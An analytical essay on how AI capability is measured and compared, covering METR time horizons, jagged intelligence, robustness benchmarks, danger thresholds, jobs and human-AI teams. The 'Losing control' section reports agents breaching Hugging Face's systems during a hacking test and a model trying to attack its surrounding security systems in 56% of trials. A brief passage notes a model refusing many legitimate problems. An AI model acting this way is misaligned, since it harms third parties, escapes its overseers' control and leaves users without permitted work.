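METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, avoids arbitrary units by measuring AI in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software. For most of them, several engineers tried the task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the other 29%, it used an expert's estimate.

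The method is a form of item response theory in which the length of a task stands in for its difficulty. If an AI's horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where β is the slope. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so it should complete half of the 4-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, chosen here for illustration, it would complete 35% of the 8-minute tasks and 23% of the 16-minute ones.

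Minutes have a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. An AI with a two-hour horizon can handle tasks twice as long as an AI with a one-hour horizon, but this doesn't make it twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

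Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equal either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also found that METR's published horizons, on a logarithmic scale, match an abstract measure of ability almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be better for ranking AIs by capability than for measuring how many minutes of work each can do.

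An AI system's time horizon in minutes also depends on which people METR times. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers completed tasks drawn from maintaining METR's code about ten times as fast as outside testers did. If a different group took twice as long on every task, all the horizons would double, but the ratios between AI systems would stay the same. The ratios are therefore more trustworthy than the minutes.

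People can be placed on this scale too. Lewis puts the horizon of METR's human testers at about an hour and a half, an eighth of Opus 4.6's. That gap reflects a real difference in which tasks they completed, but Lewis doesn't think it shows that the best models are ten times as good as a software engineer, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

### "Twice as smart"

To say that one mind is twice as smart as another, someone has to choose a quantity to measure, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's capability is about 1.7 times GPT-4's. Under their formula for converting capability into a time horizon, GPT-5's horizon is about 48 times GPT-4's. Neither figure is a better measure of how many times smarter GPT-5 is.

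The same thing happens with people. Lewis imagines two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first has 1.5 times as many correct answers, but is 2.25 times as good when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which are 6 to 4 for the first and 4 to 6 for the second. Measured by the odds of winning, the best chess programs are in effect infinitely better than people, because they never lose to a person, but few people would describe their chess ability that way.

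People who say "twice as smart" could usually say something with a clear meaning instead, such as "twice as fast", "half as many errors" or "tasks twice as long". Ability has no natural unit, but some differences in ability are still larger than others. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no natural unit either, though the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, the best chess programs are further ahead of the world champion than the champion is ahead of the next-best player.

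## Will the unevenness of AI abilities last?

If AI systems come to outperform people on every ability, they will be smarter no matter how the abilities are weighted. If people keep some advantages, the answer may still depend on the weighting.

AI could remain uneven even after surpassing people at everything. For example, a system could be much better at mathematics than at planning but better than people at both. Even if AI never catches up with people at some abilities, those gaps can come to matter less in an overall comparison. In the earlier example with leads of 20 points and deficits of 60, a machine came out ahead only if its weak abilities got less than a quarter of the weight. If its leads grew to 60 points and its deficits shrank to 20, it would come out ahead as long as its weak abilities got less than three quarters of the weight, and most people would agree that it ranked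 higher.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues posted a working paper that described a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does tasks on one side of the frontier and fails at tasks on the other, even when the two kinds of task look about equally hard. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which 758 management consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

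One kind of assignment involved developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues from interview notes. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

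The experiment tested only one model, now long out of date, on two kinds of work, so it is weak evidence about AI today. It is better evidence about how well people can predict AI's mistakes, because experienced consultants couldn't tell which of their own everyday tasks GPT-4 would get wrong.

*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In July 2024, Karpathy used it to describe the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex math problems but struggled with some "very dumb" ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within minutes with a link to their paper, and Karpathy admitted he might have come across it before.

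Both terms depend on what people find hard. The failures look jagged because people expected the tasks to be easy. That surprise could disappear if AI stopped failing at them, or if people learned which tasks it is likely to fail. ADeLe's programs, which predict success from the demands of each question, are a step towards that knowledge, though the failures would remain.

### The case that the unevenness is deep

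In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI's puzzling failures have not gone away as the systems have improved. A model may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another, or summarize one book accurately and then, just as confidently, summarize a book that doesn't exist. She says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI.

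This is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, which mean that a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too. Mitchell is asking whether a model that solves one problem will also solve another that people consider similar. A new model could beat its predecessor on every benchmark and still fail at problems much like ones it can solve.

She attributes the failures to how language models learn. They start by predicting the next word in a text, while people actively look for information, have bodies and care about what happens to them. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, so he has no obvious reason to talk AI down. But his remark is an expert's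 opinion about the models of 2025 and doesn't show that later ones will have the same fault.

Mitchell's main example comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause to each that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

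| Model | Score without the extra clause | Score with it | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The researchers also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. This made little difference to some models, though a few weaker ones did much better. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

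The drops are large, but they don't establish that much. For example, o1-preview solved 77% of the problems, which it would hardly have done if it couldn't separate relevant from irrelevant information at all. The paper also says that nobody would expect a pupil who understood mathematics to be confused by a change of names. That is probably true, but the extra number in the kiwi problem might well confuse a pupil, because school problems rarely contain numbers that aren't needed.

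*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rules out the simplest explanation, that models do worse because the problems are longer. Adding a neutral clause of the same length had no measurable effect if the clause contained no number, but lowered scores by 5 to 7 points if it did. The misleading clauses lowered scores by about 10 points, so some of the drop came from what they seemed to mean.

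### Newer models

The best recent models seem much harder to distract. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding irrelevant context changed the average score of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1 points and that of GPT-5.5 by at most 0.5. The illusion in the title is that a steady average can hide many changed answers. If 50 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and 48 go from wrong to right, the score falls by only 0.2 points. But models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so only changes beyond that normal variation count as distraction.

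Models still do somewhat worse when the whole story of a problem is rewritten. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) kept each GSM8K problem's numbers and answer but changed what it was about, so that a spreading plague might become a rumour. All 14 models they tested did worse. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points at its medium reasoning setting, and about 9 when the rewritten problems were ones other researchers had already altered, for example by adding distractions. These figures probably exaggerate the weakness, because Singh and colleagues discarded many rewritten problems that three other models had all solved.

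Changing how competition problems are presented lowers some models' accuracy much more than others'. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell by 26% when problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, were rewritten as descriptions of realistic situations. That is a serious drop, although GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem and the AIME has just 30 problems a year. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) instead scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as making it snake across the page. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, in large part because it refused to attempt most problems that involved manipulating symbols. Those refusals are failures of performance, but they are weak evidence about whether Claude could have solved the problems.

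Smaller models are still easy to distract. *DAGGER* (2026) found that adding distractions to mathematics problems in Bangla lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points, and the best of these models was the fairly small Qwen 3-8B. The kiwi problem looks more like a weakness that fades as models improve than a permanent limit of language models. GPT-5's trouble with realistic situations is better evidence for Mitchell, since most real uses of mathematics involve understanding a situation.

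### Abilities that leave few traces

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) try to explain why some gaps last longer than others. AI models learn mostly from what people write and do, but much of the thinking behind it never appears in the data. A finished proof, for example, doesn't record the moment when its author noticed that the first approach was hopeless. The paper uses "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, by analogy with the dark matter that astronomers infer from its effects on galaxies.

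The paper lists six areas: monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, coming up with new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. To find out whether developers measure these, the researchers collected the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the benchmarks into three tiers, from functions AI has mastered to those AI research has rarely explored. Almost all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. Two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires people or models to discover unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with customers.

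In the paper's own example, the researchers asked three models, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and the pieces, but they often chose impossible positions, such as one with Black already in check on White's turn. In a longer session, Claude Code kept repeating the failed approach, although the program already included a chess library that could have checked the positions. According to the paper, a novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would at least have made sure the page worked as intended.

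This is a good example of poor self-monitoring, but it also weakens the claim that benchmarks don't measure this ability. If a programming job can reveal that a model doesn't check its work, programming benchmarks must partly measure whether models check theirs. The sorting method would not show this, because it included only the functions each benchmark was designed to test.

Mineault and colleagues accept that developers may fix the chess example, but say that AI's failures would still be hard to predict. That is fair, but it means no single fix could count against their claim. A better test would be whether surprising failures become rarer with each generation of models when people look equally hard for them.

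They propose training models on records of how people think, including eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, and suggest starting with about 500 hours of data. They don't claim to know this will work. They also accept that ordinary AI research might remove the unevenness first, and it has largely done so for one of their two exceptions.

### What it means to close a gap

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 built it from puzzles that people find easy and AI found very hard. According to ARC Prize, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. OpenAI reported 95.0% in September 2026. The August 2026 version of *Cognitive Dark Matter* still says that models struggle with the ARC-AGI puzzles, though by then this was truer of ARC-AGI-3 than of ARC-AGI-2.

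Developers nearly closed this gap in 14 months, which is strong evidence against the idea that models can't learn to find unfamiliar rules without some new kind of data from human minds. But a high score doesn't prove that a model has the ability the test was meant to measure. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because it had been relying on their wording.

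The answers to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are hidden, so models probably didn't score 95% by memorizing them, but developers may have trained the models on very similar puzzles. In that case, the models would be less good at finding rules in other tasks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 seem to offer a way to check this, since they also have unfamiliar rules. Models scored under 1% on them in March 2026, late in the rise of ARC-AGI-2 scores, so what they had learned by then did not carry over well. By September, GPT-6 Astra had closed most or all of the gap between the two tests, depending on the harness.

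This history has two plausible explanations. Models may still lack a general ability to handle new rules, and developers may have to teach them each new kind of test. Or that general ability may be growing, which would explain why the second gap closed faster than the first. Low scores at launch don't show which is right, because nobody launches a benchmark of this kind if AI already does well on it.

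For many purposes it may not matter which reading is right. Mitchell says in the interview that models trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics may rarely need to transfer what they know to a new area. If developers can train a model on every common kind of work, poor generalisation will show up mainly in work that is new or leaves few records. A new employee's first week, with its unwritten rules and half-explained requests, would probably test generalisation better than another set of puzzles.

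Mitchell also doubts that a job is just a list of tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems beat doctors on some benchmarks. The shortage shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't show that AI reads scans badly, because the number of radiologists hospitals need also depends on demand for scans, the law and patients' preferences.

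### Long tasks

Long tasks are a good place to look for lasting gaps, because a small early mistake can ruin hours of work. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. A person who is less accurate at each step may still do better by noticing mistakes and correcting them.

Mineault and colleagues looked for this difference in METR's data. Their curves give the chance of completing a task of length t as

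0.5^((t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, k is 1. A lower k means that the risk falls as the work goes on. They estimate k at about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for METR's human testers. The table applies the formula to tasks much shorter and much longer than h.

| Length of task | Constant risk | AI models since GPT-4 | Human testers |
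| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of h | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| Equal to h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times h | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, h rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the shape of the curve stayed about the same. The paper takes this as a sign that models make fewer mistakes but have not become better at recovering from them.

That may be right, but the shape of a curve doesn't determine who does better. The human testers' h is only about an hour and a half. On these curves, Mythos is ahead of them on every task shorter than about 230 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. At that length, both would succeed less than 2% of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it is far beyond the 16-hour tasks used to estimate the human curve. But people's better recovery from mistakes, if they have it, doesn't put them ahead on the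 tasks METR measures.

Humans may not be better than models at recovering from mistakes. METR's human results come from many people with different skills. People who don't suit a task fail even at short ones, while experts often succeed at long ones. Pooling their results flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so the human curve could be this flat even if no individual recovered from mistakes any better than a model does.

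Even a perfect score on METR's tasks wouldn't show whether an AI could run a household for a month, fold laundry or change a tyre. The classification Mineault and colleagues use lists touch among the abilities AI research has rarely explored, and motor coordination among those with partial progress. People could therefore keep their advantage in physical work for many years after losing it in computer work. How much that matters to a comparison of intelligence depends on whether physical skill is part of intelligence.

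### Do people and models fail on the same questions?

Two test-takers can have the same score and fail on completely different questions. Researchers can measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Error consistency is

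(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If they actually agree on 84% of the questions, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 means their failures overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

A low value would support Mitchell's view that AI makes unhumanlike errors, even if AI and people scored equally. Haznitrama and colleagues made a similar comparison using versions of a test rather than single questions. Of their ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which versions they did poorly on. This may mean that better models fail in more humanlike ways, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

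Bizarre errors also matter less to a ranking as they become rarer. A model that fails on 1% of questions is more accurate than a person who fails on 10%, even if all the model's errors are bizarre. Such errors matter more to someone supervising the model, because they make it harder to guess where to check. Mitchell mentions chatbots that write a coherent short story and then answer questions about it in strange ways, which a teacher who read only the story would have no reason to expect.

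### Tests look where people still lead

AI's abilities seem uneven partly because people focus on what it can't do. Researchers keep making new benchmarks for tasks AI still fails, as ARC Prize does, and the public soon loses interest in the tasks it can do. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the news barely covered GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test in 2025. Even if most gaps close, people will hear about the ones that remain.

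Choosing tests this way can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The designer keeps only the 500 or so that the model got wrong, so its score on the finished benchmark is 0%. If the same model tries again, it will get about half of them right without having improved. Models' answers to real questions are less random than this, but when designers pick questions because current models failed on them, some of those failures will be bad luck that the next model doesn't share. The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, and some of the narrowing isn't real progress.

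Few tests are made up of things that AI can do and people can't. Such a test might ask people to answer questions in 50 languages, or to read a thousand pages in a minute and find the contradictions. People would do terribly, and their abilities would look uneven to anyone who used AI as the standard. Scientific American makes this point about human memory, which has to fit inside a skull. We don't usually think of our own abilities as uneven because we use them as the standard.

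To find out how many gaps are left, researchers would have to choose tasks without first checking who does well on them. They could, for example, ask a random sample of people to record what they did at random moments of the day, and then test AI on those tasks. Such a test would include a lot of conversation, cooking and driving, and some spreadsheet work. But like ARC-AGI-3, it would miss what AI can do that people can't.

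## Which decisions depend on an overall ranking

Branford and Kraft cite work that sorts the users of AI tests by what they need. Developers want to find errors, managers want to pick a model, regulators want to know whether a system is ready for use, and researchers want to know what models can do in general. An overall score may help a manager who has to buy one model for a thousand employees with different jobs. It's much less useful for working out which systems are dangerous, how to keep control of them, which jobs will change, and when people should work with AI.

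### Dangerous abilities

AI companies already judge how dangerous a model is one domain at a time. OpenAI, for example, has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

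In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a particular file.

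None of this depended on a human score. Comparing a model with people could even be misleading, because an attack that some experts could also carry out is still dangerous if a model can do it for anyone who asks. The two conditions are imprecise, since someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which are well protected. But an overall ranking would require a much larger judgement, such as how far skill at hacking makes up for a poor memory.

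Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 takes the same approach. Anthropic judged in July that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. It also judged that Opus 5 had not crossed a separate threshold for AI research. Each judgement concerns a separate entry in an ability profile, and none requires combining the entries into an overall score.

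Companies can set safeguards by domain too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two forms have the same underlying abilities, so asking which is smarter would not help decide who should have access to Mythos.

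Tests for dangerous abilities often measure a person and a machine together, rather than the machine alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this is in effect what happens when we test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The danger depends on how much more the person can do with the model than without it. A model with less knowledge of virology than a professional could still be a great help to someone with almost none.

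Thresholds by domain only cover dangers somebody has thought of. A model might also stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. Since the abilities of AI models tend to rise together, a large jump in overall capability is a good reason to look for dangers the thresholds miss. This modest use of an overall ranking only requires ranking models against each other.

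### Losing control

People who worry about losing control of AI usually have in mind systems that surpass humans more broadly. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a worldwide ban, arguing that no technical solution in sight would keep people in control of AI "vastly smarter and more capable than us". It describes these systems as fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's national security institutions.

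Only the first part of this description is about intelligence. Autonomy depends largely on what people allow a system to do, and the ability to overpower a country is a form of power. A system can be intelligent without having much of either, so a brilliant system that only answers questions about proteins may be less of a threat than a mediocre one that controls a power grid.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in the distant past, but they can do far more because they have better knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can focus on limiting the power of AI systems even as the systems become more capable, for example by restricting their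 access, monitoring what they do and building in ways to stop them.

Power has often grown without intelligence in the history of technology, but a large increase in intelligence may still bring more power. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, surely in large part because of our intelligence. A sufficiently capable system might also get access that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. A system's abilities still matter when its power is limited, because the limits are only useful if it can't get around them.

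But only some of an AI's abilities matter here, as with Soares and Yudkowsky's forecasts of AI's impact. The fear of losing control is justified only if AI comes close to dominating people in the abilities both would use in a struggle for power, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. If people were still clearly better at one of these, they might be able to use it to keep control, though how much it protected them would depend on the ability.

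How a system tends to use its abilities also matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. Someone ranking the models by ability alone would have expected the opposite. The results suggest that researchers have to measure behaviour separately from ability. They are only weak evidence that Astra is safe in general, because the tests were OpenAI's own simulations and another test might rank the two models differently.

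Overall rankings of models play a small part in such judgements. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, meaning it was very unlikely to cause harm by acting against its developers' intentions. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it noted that the new model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparing overall capability is a reasonable starting point, because a weaker model is usually also worse at evading control. It wouldn't be enough on its own, since a model can be weaker overall and still be better at deceiving people.

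### Jobs

A forecast of which jobs AI will change needs even more detail. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), the economist Alex Imas points out that most jobs involve many tasks, only some of which AI will automate. A pocket calculator could do sums much faster than an accountant in the 1960s, but it couldn't replace the accountant.

Suppose an accountant spends 40% of her time on bookkeeping, 30% on checking clients' accounts and 30% on giving advice. If AI takes over the first two tasks completely, she can serve about 3.3 times as many clients in the same hours. If lower prices then double the demand for accountancy, firms will need 40% fewer accountants. If demand rises fourfold, they will need 20% more. But if AI can also give advice, firms may need no accountants, even though advice was less than a third of the job.

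No one could predict any of this from an AI system's overall level of intelligence. Two systems could have the same average score across the three tasks but affect accountants quite differently because one is good at bookkeeping and the other at advice. The last task AI is unable to do may matter more than all the tasks it already does, and an average doesn't show which task that is.

A list of tasks can also help predict where AI will improve next. AI companies now train models by having them attempt thousands of problems and rewarding the methods that work. Metz explains that this works well for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its test. It works less well for creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, says that programming is therefore not representative of everything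 AI does. Someone who assumed that AI was improving as fast at everything as it is at programming would probably expect it to take over other work too soon.

However, task-by-task forecasts go out of date quickly. Imas himself says that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 are gone. A forecaster needs to know both how good AI is at each task and how fast it is improving. Since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, the overall trend is a reasonable first guess for tasks that nobody has measured.

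Even if AI became better than people at every task, that ranking wouldn't settle whether people would still be employed, because employment also depends on what other work the AI could do instead. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or hold 20 consultations, while a person can write one report or hold two consultations. Although the AI is better at both, if there isn't enough computing power for all the work, it still makes sense to have the AI write reports and the person hold consultations. Each consultation takes the place of five reports the AI could have written, but only half a report the person could have written. Economists call this comparative advantage.

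The person does much worse if computing power is plentiful. Suppose running the AI costs $1 an hour, or 5 cents per consultation. A person who held two consultations an hour could then earn only 10 cents an hour, unless clients would pay more for a human. The AI is equally far ahead of people in both cases, but the person might have a good job in only one of them.

### Working with AI

An employer may have to decide whether an AI system should work alone or with a person. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Results were better in tasks that involved creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested these.

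People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

The earlier example of a person and an AI who are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, shows how this can happen. Both will be wrong on only 4% of questions, so the pair will be right 96% of the time if the person always knows which answer to trust. If the person tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the pair will be right 80% of the time, which is no better than either alone.

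Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%. Both are right on 54% of questions, and exactly one is right on 42%. To beat the AI alone, the person must choose the right answer in more than 86% of their disagreements. Someone who is poor at the task will probably find that difficult and would do better to accept the AI's answer every time, while someone who is good at it is more likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

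When a person and an AI work together, it helps to know which is better at the particular task, but not which is smarter overall. The result also depends on whether they make different mistakes and whether the person can tell which of them is right. If an AI fails in ways that people find bizarre, its mistakes will overlap less with theirs, which is an advantage. But if people can't predict those failures, they may not catch them, as happened to many of the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand strategy case.

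The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them involved systems much weaker than today's. Kulveit and colleagues cite several other studies, with mixed results. In a 2024 study, people and AI together assessed the quality of medical evidence with 89 to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. In another, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote most of the text, because they stuck too closely to its draft. A 2021 study found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner, since people may find it harder to predict. An employer who chose the top model by its ranking alone could therefore end up with a worse team.

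Kulveit and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate people and AI working together, and that the usual practice of comparing them against each other encourages developers to build replacements for people. They suggest starting with real problems from open-source software projects. Some programmers would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some would exchange work with it, while the AI would also work alone. Researchers would count the problems solved, check the quality of the code and record how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

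This is a good design, partly because it includes the AI working alone. Without that group, researchers could find that people do better with AI than without it and not notice that the AI would have done better by itself. Testing people's skills afterwards is also useful, because a team may do well while its human member slowly forgets how to do the job.

The main objection is that such experiments are slow and expensive, and their results depend on which people take part and how used they are to working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and would keep ordinary benchmarks for quick checks, use AI systems that imitate human partners for early experiments, and save real participants for systems nearly ready for release. They acknowledge that the imitations probably leave out much of people's tiredness, emotions and biases, which are among the reasons teams fail.

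I doubt that new tests would change what developers build as much as Kulveit and colleagues hope. Companies can earn a lot from systems that work without supervision, and would want to build them whatever the benchmarks measured. But an employer choosing how to use a system needs to know how well it works with people, which a test of the system competing against people doesn't measure.

### "Superintelligence" in public documents

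In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban building "superintelligence" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

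The first half of the definition is an overall comparison with people, and the second half is about power. Because the two are joined by "or", a system with a single extremely dangerous ability could meet the definition even if it was worse than people at nearly everything else.

The first half would be much harder to apply, because it requires deciding which people set the standard and how finely to divide the fields. Those decisions would matter a great deal in court, because people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

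The bill also includes a pause on advanced AI, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training rather than by a ranking or a profile. A system generally counts as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Developers can calculate how much computing they will use before they start training, when there is no model to test. But this amount doesn't measure what the model can do, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

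The other use of the word came from President Trump. His executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their own documents. A few days earlier, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had noted that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the change is meant to improve AI's public image at a time when many Americans blame the technology for rising electricity prices and lost jobs.

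The order does define "Super Intelligence", for now giving it the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, regardless of how the systems compare with humans. A spam filter would therefore count as super intelligence. If the Sanders and Casar bill used the term in this sense, it would ban most of the AI that people have used for decades.

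The same problem affects other announcements. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It aims to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). As the order uses the term, this means leading in AI, but in Bostrom's sense it would mean that America already had machines much smarter than the best human brains.

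Six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. It calls on every company that trains and deploys the most advanced ("frontier") models to monitor them in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have outside auditors check the controls. This approach is much like the companies' own thresholds, and it doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether a model is smarter than people.

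The order's definition may not last. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could put it into law. If the new definition requires a system to be smarter than people, its drafters will have to specify which people and which tasks they mean.
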